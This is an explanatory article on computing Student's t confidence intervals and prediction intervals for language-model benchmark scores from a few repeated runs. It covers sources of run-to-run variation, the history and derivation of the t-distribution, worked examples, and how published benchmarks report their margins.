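# Student's t intervals for benchmark scores from a few evaluation runs

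## What is being repeated when an evaluation is run several times?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers usually summarize a language model's results as one number, such as the percentage of questions it got right. That number often changes when the same model is run on the same benchmark again, so careful evaluators run it three, five or ten times and report an average with a margin of error. With so few scores, they usually calculate the margin from Student's t-distribution. Many evaluators still run a benchmark only once. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) list reporting single-run scores that hide uncertainty among the habits that commercial pressure encourages.

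The meaning of the margin of error depends on what varied between runs, and evaluators use the word "repeat" for several different things.

### Questions, runs and run scores

Suppose a benchmark has q questions. A run is one pass over all of them. The evaluator marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the run score is the average of the q marks. After n runs, the evaluator has n run scores, x_1 to x_n.

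Each question i also has a probability p_i, the share of right answers the model would give if it met that question again and again under the same settings. For many questions p_i is 1 or 0, or so close that nobody would notice. The others are undecided questions, which the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. The long-run mean score μ is the average of these probabilities:

μ = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_q) / q

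A benchmark of four questions with p_i equal to 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 has a long-run mean of 0.625. Each run scores either 0.5 or 0.75, because only the result on the third question varies between runs.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the raw scores into probabilities:

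probability of token k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

The temperature T controls how random the choice is. The software then draws a token according to these probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service agent with four possible next steps, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.64, escalates the case with probability 0.20, asks for clarification with probability 0.14 and denies the request with probability 0.02. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.87, and raising T to 2 reduces it to 0.45.

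Each drawn token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the probabilities for the next token, so one different draw changes the probabilities of everything that follows. Two attempts at a maths problem may begin with the same sentence, then differ in a single word, and go on to use different methods and reach different answers.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that always produces the same stream from the same starting number, called its seed. Fixing the seed can make a sampled run repeatable on a machine the evaluator controls, but may not on a hosted model. In a small check, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports that a self-controlled server reproduced 34 of 34 calls exactly, while a third-party host reproduced none of four, though the host may have discarded the seed. OpenAI's *reproducible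 outputs with the seed parameter* promises only a "best effort". Microsoft's *reproducible output*, which covers the same feature, warns that answers can still vary when both the seed and the identifier of the server configuration match.

#### Temperature 0

As the temperature T approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1, and software treats T = 0 as always picking that token, which is called greedy decoding. This procedure has no random step, but outputs still vary between runs. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) reports running five models on eight tasks ten times each, at settings meant to be deterministic, and finding that accuracy varied by up to 15%.

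The cause is computer arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the chip splits up its sums. That size varies with who else is online, which users can't see or control. The post also corrected the popular explanation that the cause was parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one graphics processor (GPU), gave the same bits every time.

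Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

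Rounding can change the chosen token only where two candidates are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared 32,640 of a small model's token choices when inputs were processed alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed 62 times, always among the 4.3% of choices with the narrowest gap, and never when they repeated the solo run. If each token changed independently at that rate, about one in 500, an answer of 365 tokens would have an even chance of containing a change. In their separate test on school maths problems, a similar share of answers, 53.8%, differed somewhere between the two batch sizes.

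At ordinary temperatures, rounding probably adds little to the variation that sampling already causes. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times alongside varying other prompts and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved because the softmax curve is flat at its ends. Fu and colleagues correctly conclude that this must affect sampled text too, but a token whose probability drifts from 0.60 to 0.62 still isn't chosen about four times in ten.

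The effect on scores can be large when the benchmark is small. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran greedy decoding on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy (a measure of spread, defined below) was 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a maths contest of 30 questions, and 1.04 points on the larger MATH500. In one split between two answers, "know" was ahead of "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one set-up and behind it by 0.01 points on another. These standard deviations measure variation across hardware and batch sizes, so an evaluator who uses one machine and one batch size should expect less variation.

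#### Why greedy decoding is no cure

Setting the temperature to 0 changes what is being measured. If the answer is a single token with two options, the model always gets a question with p_i = 0.6 right and always gets one with p_i = 0.4 wrong. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes an example from Miller in which the expected score on true-or-false questions rises from 2/3 to 3/4 as the temperature drops from 1 to 0. These figures would arise, for instance, if the number of questions at each level of p_i were proportional to p_i. The average p_i would then be 2/3, and three quarters of the questions would have p_i above 1/2.

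Evaluators often cannot set the temperature to 0. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) notes that GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 reject the temperature setting, so evaluators get whatever sampling the provider has chosen. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) reports the broadest recent test, which sent the same 70 requests to fourteen commercial deployments five times a day on two days. Each request asked whether a document met a requirement. Every deployment varied its output on at least one request, and twelve changed at least one verdict. Eight deployments refused temperature 0, and the four from Google accept the setting but ignore it. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model that ran at temperature 0, still changed its verdict on 4 of the 70 requests in a single day through Anthropic's service. Anthropic warns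 developers that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic".

Suzuki also ran the cleanest test of the batching explanation. An open-weight model on a private server handled requests from eight simultaneous senders. With the batch-proof routines on, repeats of the same request returned byte-identical text across all 350 answers. With only those routines off, the text varied on 58 of the 70 requests but the verdict varied on only 5, so most differences in wording did not affect the score.

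#### Agents

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It writes a command, software runs it, and the model reads the result and continues. If two runs differ by one token, that may lead to a different search query or file edit, after which the runs face different situations. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), runs of coding agents often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, attributes its largest differences between runs to tasks that span several applications, where an early difference can grow over more decisions.

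The environment can also change between runs. Hydari and Iqbal list live databases, web pages, clocks and timeouts among the sources of variation, and fixing the random seed doesn't stop a web page from changing. An evaluator can prevent much of this variation by using recorded tool outputs or a fresh copy of the environment for each run. Without such measures, the second run partly tests a different task.

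### Five kinds of repeat and their targets

A target is the quantity that an interval is meant to contain. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) shows how the target depends on what varies. Each model answered 15 questions about bird flu 30 times with the wording unchanged, then answered five variants of every question 30 times each. The paper calls the first case repeatability and the second reproducibility. Suzuki uses "reproducibility" for agreement across days and machines, so it is safer to name the target than to rely on these terms.

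| What changes between runs | What stays fixed | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sampling and the server's load | Model, prompt, settings, questions, host | Long-run mean score of this system on these questions |
| The prompt's wording | Model, settings, questions | Mean score over a stated family of prompts |
| The random seed | Everything the seed does not control | As in the first row if the seed controls only sampling; otherwise a mean over whatever else it controls, such as the choice of worked examples |
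| The trained model | Training recipe, prompt, questions | Mean score of models that this recipe produces |
| The day or the host | Model name, prompt, questions | Mean score of the service over a stated period or set of hosts |

These targets can differ widely. Biderman and colleagues scored Mistral-7B at 50.1% on a set of science questions with one common prompt style and 72.4% with another. A hundred runs with the first prompt would estimate the first score precisely but provide no information about the second. The same problem arises with retraining. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training the same network several times under identical settings produced substantially different models, and no amount of sampling from one finished model can measure that variation.

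Changes of day and host are easier to overlook because the evaluator has altered nothing. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs on a given day for every request, but one or two verdicts, depending on the route, differed between the days. Claude Haiku 4.5's text varied on 31 of 70 requests through one host and on 2 through another. An evaluator who did all five runs in one afternoon through one host would have seen neither difference.

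The questions are the same in all five rows. Repeated runs on those questions cannot determine how the model would do on new questions of the same kind, which is a separate target for estimation.

### The statistical terms

Imagine five run scores of 71, 74, 70, 73 and 72 percent. Their mean, written x̄, is 72. It estimates the long-run mean μ, which nobody observes. The run-to-run standard deviation s measures how far the scores typically lie from their mean:

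s = √( Σ (x_j − x̄)² / (n − 1) )

The squared distances from 72 are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10. Dividing by 4 gives 2.5, and the square root of 2.5 is s ≈ 1.6 points.

A distribution describes which values a random quantity can take and how often it takes them. The normal distribution is the symmetrical bell curve, with about 68% of values within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. Run scores are identically distributed if they all come from the same distribution. They are independent if someone who already knew that distribution could not predict some of the scores any better by seeing the others.

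A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a fixed procedure and meant to contain an unknown target value. Coverage is how often the procedure's intervals contain that target. If many evaluators each made five fresh runs and computed a 95% interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the target, provided the procedure works as intended. Any single interval either contains it or does not. Coverage also depends on the target, so intervals that contain the mean score for one prompt 95% of the time may contain the mean over all reasonable prompts far less often.

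Student's t interval has exactly its nominal coverage if the run scores are independent, identically distributed and normal. Independence is doubtful if, for example, all the runs of an agent read the same faulty web page. The scores are not identically distributed if the provider replaces the model halfway through. Scores on a benchmark that marks answers right or wrong are never exactly normal, since a run over q questions can produce only q + 1 different scores, so in practice the interval's coverage depends on how close to normal they are.

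## How does Student's t turn a few scores into a confidence interval?

Suppose for now that the n run scores are independent draws from one normal distribution. The evaluator doesn't know its mean, which is the long-run mean μ, or its standard deviation σ, which is the value s would approach as the number of runs grew.

With σ in hand, the interval would be easy. An average of independent normal scores is itself normal, and averaging n of them divides the standard deviation by √n, so the quantity

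Z = (x̄ − μ) / (σ/√n)

follows the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Z falls between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of experiments. Whenever it does, μ lies within 1.96σ/√n of x̄, so x̄ ± 1.96σ/√n is a 95% confidence interval.

The obvious fix, replacing σ with s, does no harm when there are hundreds of runs. But with only five, s is at least a third smaller than σ more than one time in five, which makes the interval too narrow by the same proportion.

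### Student's problem and Fisher's proof

William Sealy Gosset ran into this problem as a chemist at the Guinness brewery in Dublin, where he could run only short series of experiments. Guinness let him publish under the pseudonym "Student". In his 1908 paper *The Probable Error of a Mean*, he warned that judgments based on s and the normal curve "may become altogether misleading" as the number of experiments falls.

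Student's solution was to study the distance between x̄ and μ divided by s. He found the right distribution for this ratio, but his proof was incomplete. He worked out the first four moments of s² (the averages of its first four powers), saw that they matched those of a curve he knew, and assumed that s² followed that curve exactly. He also showed that the squared error of the mean is uncorrelated with s², then assumed that the mean and s were independent, which is a stronger property. *On Student's 1908 Article "The Probable Error of a Mean"* (Zabell, 2008) reports that the German geodesist Friedrich Robert Helmert had derived the distribution of s² in 1876, but that Student did not know of it. To check his answer, Student copied the heights and finger lengths of 3,000 criminals onto pieces of cardboard, shuffled them, drew 750 samples of four and computed the ratio for each. His curve fitted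 the resulting ratios well.

Ronald Fisher, a young Cambridge mathematician, sent Student a complete proof in 1912. Student passed it to Karl Pearson, the editor of *Biometrika*, who replied that he could not follow it. Fisher (1923) finally published a proof in *Note on Dr Burnside's recent paper on errors of observation*, where he complained that Student's work deserved to be far better known. He introduced the modern ratio, t, in 1925. Student's original ratio, z, used a standard deviation with divisor n, and the two are related by t = z√(n − 1).

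### From the scores to a pivot

The derivation needs the distribution of s as well as that of x̄. Take the squared distances of the scores from their mean, in units of σ²:

V = (n − 1)s²/σ² = Σ (x_j − x̄)²/σ²

V follows the chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, the distribution of the sum of n − 1 squared, independent standard normal draws. The number is n − 1 rather than n because the scores' differences from x̄ always add up to zero, so the last difference follows from the others.

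For example, with two runs, the mean is (x_1 + x_2)/2 and s² is (x_1 − x_2)²/2. The difference x_1 − x_2 is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ√2. Dividing it by σ√2 gives one standard normal draw, and V is the square of that draw.

Next comes the step that Student skipped, the independence of x̄ and s. Fisher treated the n scores as the coordinates of a single point in n-dimensional space. Over many experiments, independent normal scores with the same σ form a round cloud of such points, centred where every coordinate equals μ. The mean x̄ fixes how far along the main diagonal a point lies, the diagonal being the line on which all n scores are equal. The standard deviation s fixes how far the point lies from that diagonal. In a round normal cloud, the position along one line carries no information about the position at right angles to it. In symbols, the joint density of x̄ and s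 is proportional to a product in which x̄ and s never meet:

exp(−n(x̄ − μ)²/2σ²) × s^(n−2) exp(−(n − 1)s²/2σ²)

If σ is fixed and five runs happen to agree closely, their mean is therefore no more likely to be near μ than the mean of five runs that disagree.

Now divide Z by s/σ, which is the square root of V/(n − 1):

T = Z / √(V/(n − 1)) = (x̄ − μ) / (s/√n)

The unknown σ appears once above the line and once below it, so it cancels. T still contains μ, but its distribution depends only on n. Statisticians call such a quantity a pivot. The density of T is

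f(t) = Γ(n/2) / [√((n − 1)π) · Γ((n − 1)/2)] × (1 + t²/(n − 1))^(−n/2)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is symmetrical and bell-shaped like the normal curve, with more of its area far from the centre, because every so often s comes out well below σ and makes T large. As n grows, s settles near σ and the curve approaches the normal one.

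All that remains is to turn the pivot round. Choose the critical value t* so that T lies between −t* and t* with probability 95%. The inequality

−t* < (x̄ − μ)/(s/√n) < t*

is the same event, rearranged, as

x̄ − t*·s/√n < μ < x̄ + t*·s/√n

so the second has probability 95% as well. Fisher (1935), in *The Fiducial Argument in Statistical Inference*, spelled out this inversion for a one-sided limit. μ stays put throughout; the two ends of the interval are what vary from one experiment to the next.

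### Where the proof needs normal scores

Every step assumes that the runs are independent and share one distribution, but some steps depend on normality more than others. Z depends on it least, since an average tends towards the normal curve even when the individual scores aren't normal. The chi-square law for V depends on it more. The average value of s² is σ² for any distribution with a finite variance, but how widely s² scatters around σ² depends on the shape of the distribution of individual scores, and averaging the scores doesn't remove that dependence.

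x̄ and s are independent only if the scores are normally distributed, which Zabell credits Geary with first noting in 1936. For other distributions, the covariance of x̄ and s² equals the average cubed difference between a score and μ, divided by n, which is zero only if the positive and negative cubes balance. If an agent usually scores about 70 but occasionally scores 50, one such low score among five runs lowers x̄ and raises s, and the product formula no longer holds.

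### Five scores, worked through

Suppose five runs score 70.2, 71.4, 69.8, 72.0 and 70.6 percent. Their mean is 70.8, and the squared distances from it add up to 3.20, so the sample standard deviation is s = √(3.20/4) = 0.894. The standard error, s/√5, is exactly 0.4.

With four degrees of freedom, the critical value is 2.776. Multiplying it by the standard error of 0.4 gives 1.11, so the 95% confidence interval is 70.8 ± 1.11, or 69.69 to 71.91.

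The half-width depends on the data only through s, so one short table serves any benchmark:

| Runs n | Degrees of freedom | 95% critical value t* | Half-width t*/√n, in units of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12.706 | 8.98 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.303 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.776 | 1.24 |
| 8 | 7 | 2.365 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.262 | 0.72 |

Readers can check the first two rows on a calculator with Student's formulas. Written in terms of t, the probability that T lies between −c and c is (2/π)·arctan(c) for two runs and c/√(2 + c²) for three. Setting each probability to 0.95 gives c = tan(85.5°) = 12.706 for two runs and c = 4.303 for three.

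The value for two runs is large because two runs give little information about the mean. Student pointed out that the mean of a normal population has an even chance of lying between two observations. If two runs score 71 and 73, the interval from 71 to 73 is therefore a 50% confidence interval. The 95% interval is 72 ± 12.7, or 59.3 to 84.7.

A third run cuts the half-width from 8.98s to 2.48s. Most of that improvement comes from a better estimate of the spread. If σ were known, going from two runs to three would narrow the interval by only 18%. Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, thought this benefit was too little understood, and estimated that at 99% confidence three trials could detect differences one-seventh as large as two could. In his farming example, two trials of a treatment show gains of 8 and 9 tons an acre, and t for a true gain of zero is 17. If the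 second trial had shown a gain of 18 tons, the mean would be higher but t would fall to 2.6. The corresponding 95% intervals run from 2.1 to 14.9 tons and from −50.5 to 76.5 tons. The second interval includes zero despite the higher mean, since a difference of 10 tons between the trials shows that something uncontrolled has a large effect.

### What 1.96 costs

Many evaluators use "mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" for any number of runs. Fisher recommended twice the standard error as a convenient limit for large samples, but warned in the same chapter that treating the estimated standard deviation as correct "breaks down for small samples".

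The t-distribution gives the actual coverage of a nominal 95% interval that uses 1.96 as its multiplier. The interval contains μ whenever T lies between −1.96 and 1.96. For two runs, Student's formula puts the probability of this at (2/π)·arctan(1.96) = 0.700, and for three runs at 1.96/√(2 + 1.96²) = 0.811. For five runs the probability is r(3 − r²)/2 with r = 1.96/√(4 + 1.96²), which comes to 0.878. It rises to 0.909 for eight runs and 0.918 for ten. So even when every assumption holds, the interval from five runs misses μ 12% of the time, more than twice the nominal 5%.

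For the five scores above, using 1.96 would give an interval of 70.02 to 71.58. Suppose the previous version of the model had a long-run score of 71.8, established over hundreds of runs. The shorter interval excludes 71.8, which suggests that the new version is worse, but the t interval includes it.

The gap grows at higher confidence levels. For ten observations, Student compared his curve with a normal curve adjusted to have the same spread. Far from the centre, the normal curve gave odds of about 7,000 to 1 where the true odds were about 550 to 1, which he called "a false feeling of security".

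By default, the Python library NumPy divides by n rather than n − 1 when it computes a standard deviation. With five runs, this makes s about 11% too small, and coverage falls to 93% with the correct t value and to 85% with 1.96.

An evaluator who has already run the same system many times may know σ well enough to use that value, with 1.96, for a later short series. This is the one situation in which 1.96 is right, and it requires that the spread has not changed since the earlier runs. Student listed this approach as one of the two routine ways around his problem.

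### What evaluators do

The Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI) tests agents on business tasks such as searching files and querying databases. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) uses the t formula for KAMI because the normal approximation understates the uncertainty in small samples. Each KAMI run has 570 test items, built from 19 templates with random values filled in. Of the 35 model configurations, 29 had eight runs, and the other six had between three and seven because of problems with the test infrastructure. The t formula accounts for these different run counts. For the same s, a configuration with three runs, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, gets an interval three times as wide as one with eight runs. With the normal approximation's multiplier of 1.96, it would be only 1.6 times as wide.

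Two other benchmarks publish enough data to check their intervals. *EasyMath* (Karki, Kamphuis and Frey, 2025) ran three small models ten times each on simple maths questions. The smallest, SmolLM2-135M, averaged 24.08% with a standard deviation of 1.71 points. Multiplying 1.71 by 0.715, the multiplier for ten runs, gives the published margin of ±1.22 points. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), an agent solved 10, 10, 8, 10 and 13 of 25 tasks in five runs, a mean of 40.8%. The published interval of 31.9% to 49.7% matches the t interval with four degrees of freedom. Using 1.96 instead would have given 34.5% to 47.1%.

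In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) multiply s/√5 by 1.96 rather than by the t value. They say they do this for comparability with the coding benchmarks DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. With t, their margins of ±0.4 to ±1.9 points would be about ±0.6 to ±2.7. Comparability is a fair reason to report such a figure, but it would be better to label it as 1.96 standard errors than as a 95% interval.

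*BC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, uses neither formula and instead bootstraps the scores of five runs. A program draws five scores at random from the five, allowing repeats, computes their mean, and does this 10,000 times. The spread of those means determines the interval. Their standard deviation is typically 11% smaller than s/√5, for the same reason that dividing by n instead of n − 1 makes s too small. *BC-Bench* uses a version of the bootstrap called BCa, which adjusts for bias and skewness, but neither adjustment makes the interval wide enough. For normally distributed scores, its coverage should be roughly 85%, slightly lower than with 1.96.

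The phrase "95% interval from the t-distribution" doesn't specify what n counted. *scBench* (2026), which tests agents on the analysis of gene activity in single cells, runs each of 394 problems three times. It averages the three scores on each problem and applies t to the 394 averages, with 393 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 1.97. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) compares two configurations on five tasks. It combines three repeats into one score per task and configuration, which leaves five differences and four degrees of freedom. Both intervals measure variation between problems or tasks. If the run had been the unit, three runs would have given two degrees of freedom.

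### What 95% means for one interval

The procedure produces an interval that contains μ in 95% of repeated samples. This does not mean that μ has a 95% probability of lying between 69.69 and 71.91. Fisher wrote that his probability statement was true of "the aggregate of all samples without selection", and that it did not apply to any special selection of x̄ and s.

Selection is common on leaderboards. If all the assumptions held for KAMI's 35 configurations, we would expect one or two of the intervals to miss their targets. The first-place model's interval is more likely than average to lie too high, because a lucky mean helps a model reach first place. This is true even when the evaluator computes the interval correctly.

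Sometimes an interval is clearly one that doesn't merit 95% confidence. Two runs that score 97 and 99 give an interval from 85.3 to 110.7, but no benchmark score can exceed 100. Identical scores give s = 0 and an interval of no width, which nobody should trust at 95%. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts in Suzuki's test agreed within each day but not between days. Student had the same problem with his criminals' heights, which were recorded to the nearest inch. Occasionally all four men in a sample had the same height, which made s zero and the ratio infinite.

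The scores in these cases are bounded or rounded, unlike normally distributed scores. Fisher later claimed that with truly normal data nobody could identify a class of samples for which the stated probability was wrong. Buehler and Feddersen proved in 1963 that such classes exist, as Zabell recounts. Averaged over all samples, the coverage is still exactly 95%.

To state the probability that μ lies in a given range, an evaluator needs a prior distribution, which describes what they believed about μ and σ before the runs. A prior that treats all values of μ and log σ as equally plausible gives exactly the t interval, so an evaluator with that prior may say that μ lies between 69.69 and 71.91 with probability 95%. Other priors for σ change the degrees of freedom, and Zabell notes that Edgeworth, Burnside and Jeffreys reached different answers by using different priors for σ. An evaluator who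 knows that the previous version of a model scored 71 does not consider 20 and 70 equally plausible for the new one, and should get a different interval.

A 95% confidence interval also isn't a range that contains 95% of the runs. Karki and colleagues give an interval of 22.86% to 25.30% for SmolLM2-135M, but its ten runs ranged from 20.81% to 26.76%.

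## What range should the next evaluation fall in?

Suppose a colleague reruns the benchmark from the worked example once, with the same model and settings, and gets 69.0. This score falls outside the 95% confidence interval from the first five runs, which was 69.69 to 71.91. That can happen even if nothing went wrong, because the interval is meant to contain the long-run mean μ, and single runs vary around μ much more than means of five runs do. The colleague needs a prediction interval, which is built to contain a future score, or the mean of several future scores, at a stated rate.

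### From the observed mean to a future mean

Let x̄ be the mean of the n runs the evaluator already has, and ȳ the mean of m runs that someone will do later. Assume, as before, that all n + m scores are independent draws from one normal distribution. The observed mean has variance σ²/n and the future mean has variance σ²/m. When two quantities are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, so

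variance of (ȳ − x̄) = σ²/n + σ²/m = σ²(1/n + 1/m)

Both means have μ as their average, so μ cancels and the difference is normal with mean 0. Dividing it by its standard deviation would give a standard normal quantity, but σ is unknown, so s takes its place:

T = (ȳ − x̄) / (s·√(1/n + 1/m))

The standard deviation s is independent of x̄, as Fisher's geometry showed, and of ȳ, which comes from different runs. T therefore follows Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The number of future runs doesn't affect the degrees of freedom, because those runs contribute nothing to s. T lies between −t* and t* with probability 95%, which rearranges to

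x̄ − t*·s·√(1/n + 1/m) < ȳ < x̄ + t*·s·√(1/n + 1/m)

This pivot contains no unknown parameter, unlike the one behind the confidence interval. Once the later runs are finished, anyone can calculate T and check whether the prediction held, which is impossible for a confidence interval because nobody observes μ.

*Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020) traces the formula to Fisher, who derived it in 1935 for both a single new observation and a future mean. Proschan proposed the name "prediction interval" in 1953 because "confidence interval" generally referred to population parameters.

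With the worked example's mean of 70.8, s of 0.894 and t* of 2.776, the intervals are:

| Target | Multiplier of t*·s | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run mean μ | √(1/5) | 1.11 | 69.69 to 71.91 |
| Mean of five future runs | √(1/5 + 1/5) | 1.57 | 69.23 to 72.37 |
| One future run | √(1/5 + 1) | 2.72 | 68.08 to 73.52 |

The colleague's 69.0 is well inside the last interval. The first row is the limit of the prediction formula as m goes to infinity, because the mean of m future runs approaches μ.

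### Which interval to report

The confidence interval is for estimating the system's average score, and the prediction interval is for predicting the result of a rerun, with m set to the number of runs in the rerun.

A 95% confidence interval for the mean is too narrow to use as a range for the next evaluation. Under the t-distribution, an interval from five runs contains the mean of the next five runs 88% of the time and a single new run only 68% of the time. With ten runs, it contains the next single run only about 49% of the time, because the interval narrows as runs are added but individual runs vary as much as before.

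Another shortcut is to take the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, as if x̄ and s were the true μ and σ. Tian and colleagues call this the plug-in method and note that its coverage error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If scores are normally distributed, the interval contains the next run 77% of the time with three runs, 85% with five and 91% with ten.

Prediction intervals can be wide, as two benchmarks from the previous section show. For SmolLM2-135M on *EasyMath*, the prediction interval for an eleventh run is 20.0% to 28.1%. It is more than three times as wide as the confidence interval and contains all ten published runs. For the agent that wrote kernel exploits, a sixth run that solved anywhere from 5 to 15 of the 25 tasks would be consistent with its first five.

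### What the 95% refers to

As with confidence intervals, the 95% describes the procedure. R Documentation's *Prediction Interval for a Normal Distribution* distinguishes two cases. If an evaluator repeatedly takes a fresh sample, computes an interval from it and checks whether one future value falls inside, the share of values that do approaches 95%. If the evaluator instead computes a single interval and checks many future values against it, the share approaches some other number, which depends on the true μ and σ and on the interval's endpoints.

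The manual says the interval should contain close to 95% of future values. In its example, 20 values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2 give an interval from 5.89 to 13.70, which would contain 94.8% of future values.

An interval from five runs is less dependable. Most such intervals contain more than 95% of later runs, but a minority of very narrow ones bring the average down to 95%. If x̄ and s happened to equal μ and σ exactly, the interval for one future run would contain 99.8% of later runs. But in about 9% of five-run experiments, s is less than half of σ, and the interval then contains at most 87% of later runs.

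The interval must be even wider if it is meant to contain every one of several future runs. The R function can use the Bonferroni correction, a simple method that divides the permitted 5% error among those runs. For five further runs, each gets 1%, and the critical value rises from 2.776 to 4.604. The interval for the example becomes 66.3 to 75.3, more than four times as wide as the confidence interval.

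Tian and colleagues prove that the flat prior on μ and log σ, which gives the t interval, also gives prediction intervals with exact coverage. A Bayesian evaluator who holds that prior can say that the next run has a 95% probability of scoring between 68.08 and 73.52.

### Repeated runs on compass directions

Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) applied this interval to language-model scores in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models on questions about compass directions, with up to 30 repeats. One set had 100 simple questions, and the other had 5,760, which a program generated from six templates by varying the directions, means of travel and grammatical person. For example, someone walking along the east shore of a lake has the lake to the west. They ran the models at their default settings and at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, but the second set-up didn't make every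 model deterministic.

They set m equal to n, so their interval is a forecast of the result a reader would get by repeating the whole experiment with the same number of runs. Three repeats were usually enough to narrow it to a width of 0.01, or one percentage point.

That is a demanding standard. With n = m = 3, the interval is 7.03s wide, so a width of one point requires an s of 0.14 points, or about eight answers in 5,760. On the 100-question set, three runs meet it only if all three scores are identical. If one run differs from the other two by a single answer, s is 0.58 points and the interval is 4.1 points wide. Evaluators with small benchmarks should therefore not treat three repeats as a general rule.

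The choice of m also matters more as n grows:

| Observed runs n | Half-width for one future run, in units of s | Half-width for the mean of n future runs, in units of s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.97 | 3.51 |
| 5 | 3.04 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 1.01 |
| 30 | 2.08 | 0.53 |

The last column falls quickly because it assumes the rerun has as many repeats as the original experiment. A reader who can run the evaluation only once should use the middle column, where the half-width never falls below about 1.96σ. At 30 repeats the two columns differ by a factor of nearly four, so a published prediction interval is hard to interpret unless the paper states m.

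The models were from 2024 and included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists 23 October 2026 as the announced shutdown date for the two GPT versions, and Google Cloud's *model versions* lists 2025 retirement dates for both stable releases of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

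Providers are also withdrawing the controlled settings. Anthropic removed the temperature setting in the October 2026 version of its programming interface, and OpenAI now marks the seed as deprecated. The three-repeat result describes only how much those six models varied on those questions, so an evaluator has to measure s again for a current model.

Cost can rule out repeat runs. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2025), a follow-up on the 5,760 questions, compared 28 models and reported prediction intervals only "where practical". A single run of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which had the highest accuracy at 92%, cost $458. The formula needs at least two runs because s can't be calculated from one score. With two runs, the interval for a third extends 15.6s either side of their mean.

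### Why the shape matters for a single run

As n grows, x̄ gets closer to μ and s gets closer to σ, so the 95% prediction interval for one future run approaches μ ± 1.96σ. That range contains 95% of runs if the scores are normal. If they aren't, it can contain more or less than 95%, however large n is.

Suppose an agent scores 70 when its tools work and 50 when one of them fails, with a 20% chance of failure in each run. Its long-run mean μ is 66 and its standard deviation σ is 8. An evaluator who knew both numbers exactly and used μ ± 1.96σ would predict a score between 50.3 and 81.7. This interval excludes the score from a failed run, so it contains the next score 80% of the time, and it extends almost 12 points above the agent's highest possible score. By Chebyshev's inequality, μ ± 1.96σ contains the next score at least 74% of the time for any distribution with a finite variance.

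Means are less sensitive to the shape of the score distribution because high and low scores partly offset each other. For the mean of five future runs, the same evaluator would predict 66 ± 7.0, or 59.0 to 73.0. The mean falls in this range when at most two of the five runs fail. This has a probability of 94%, which is close to 95% even with only five runs and individual scores that take only two values.

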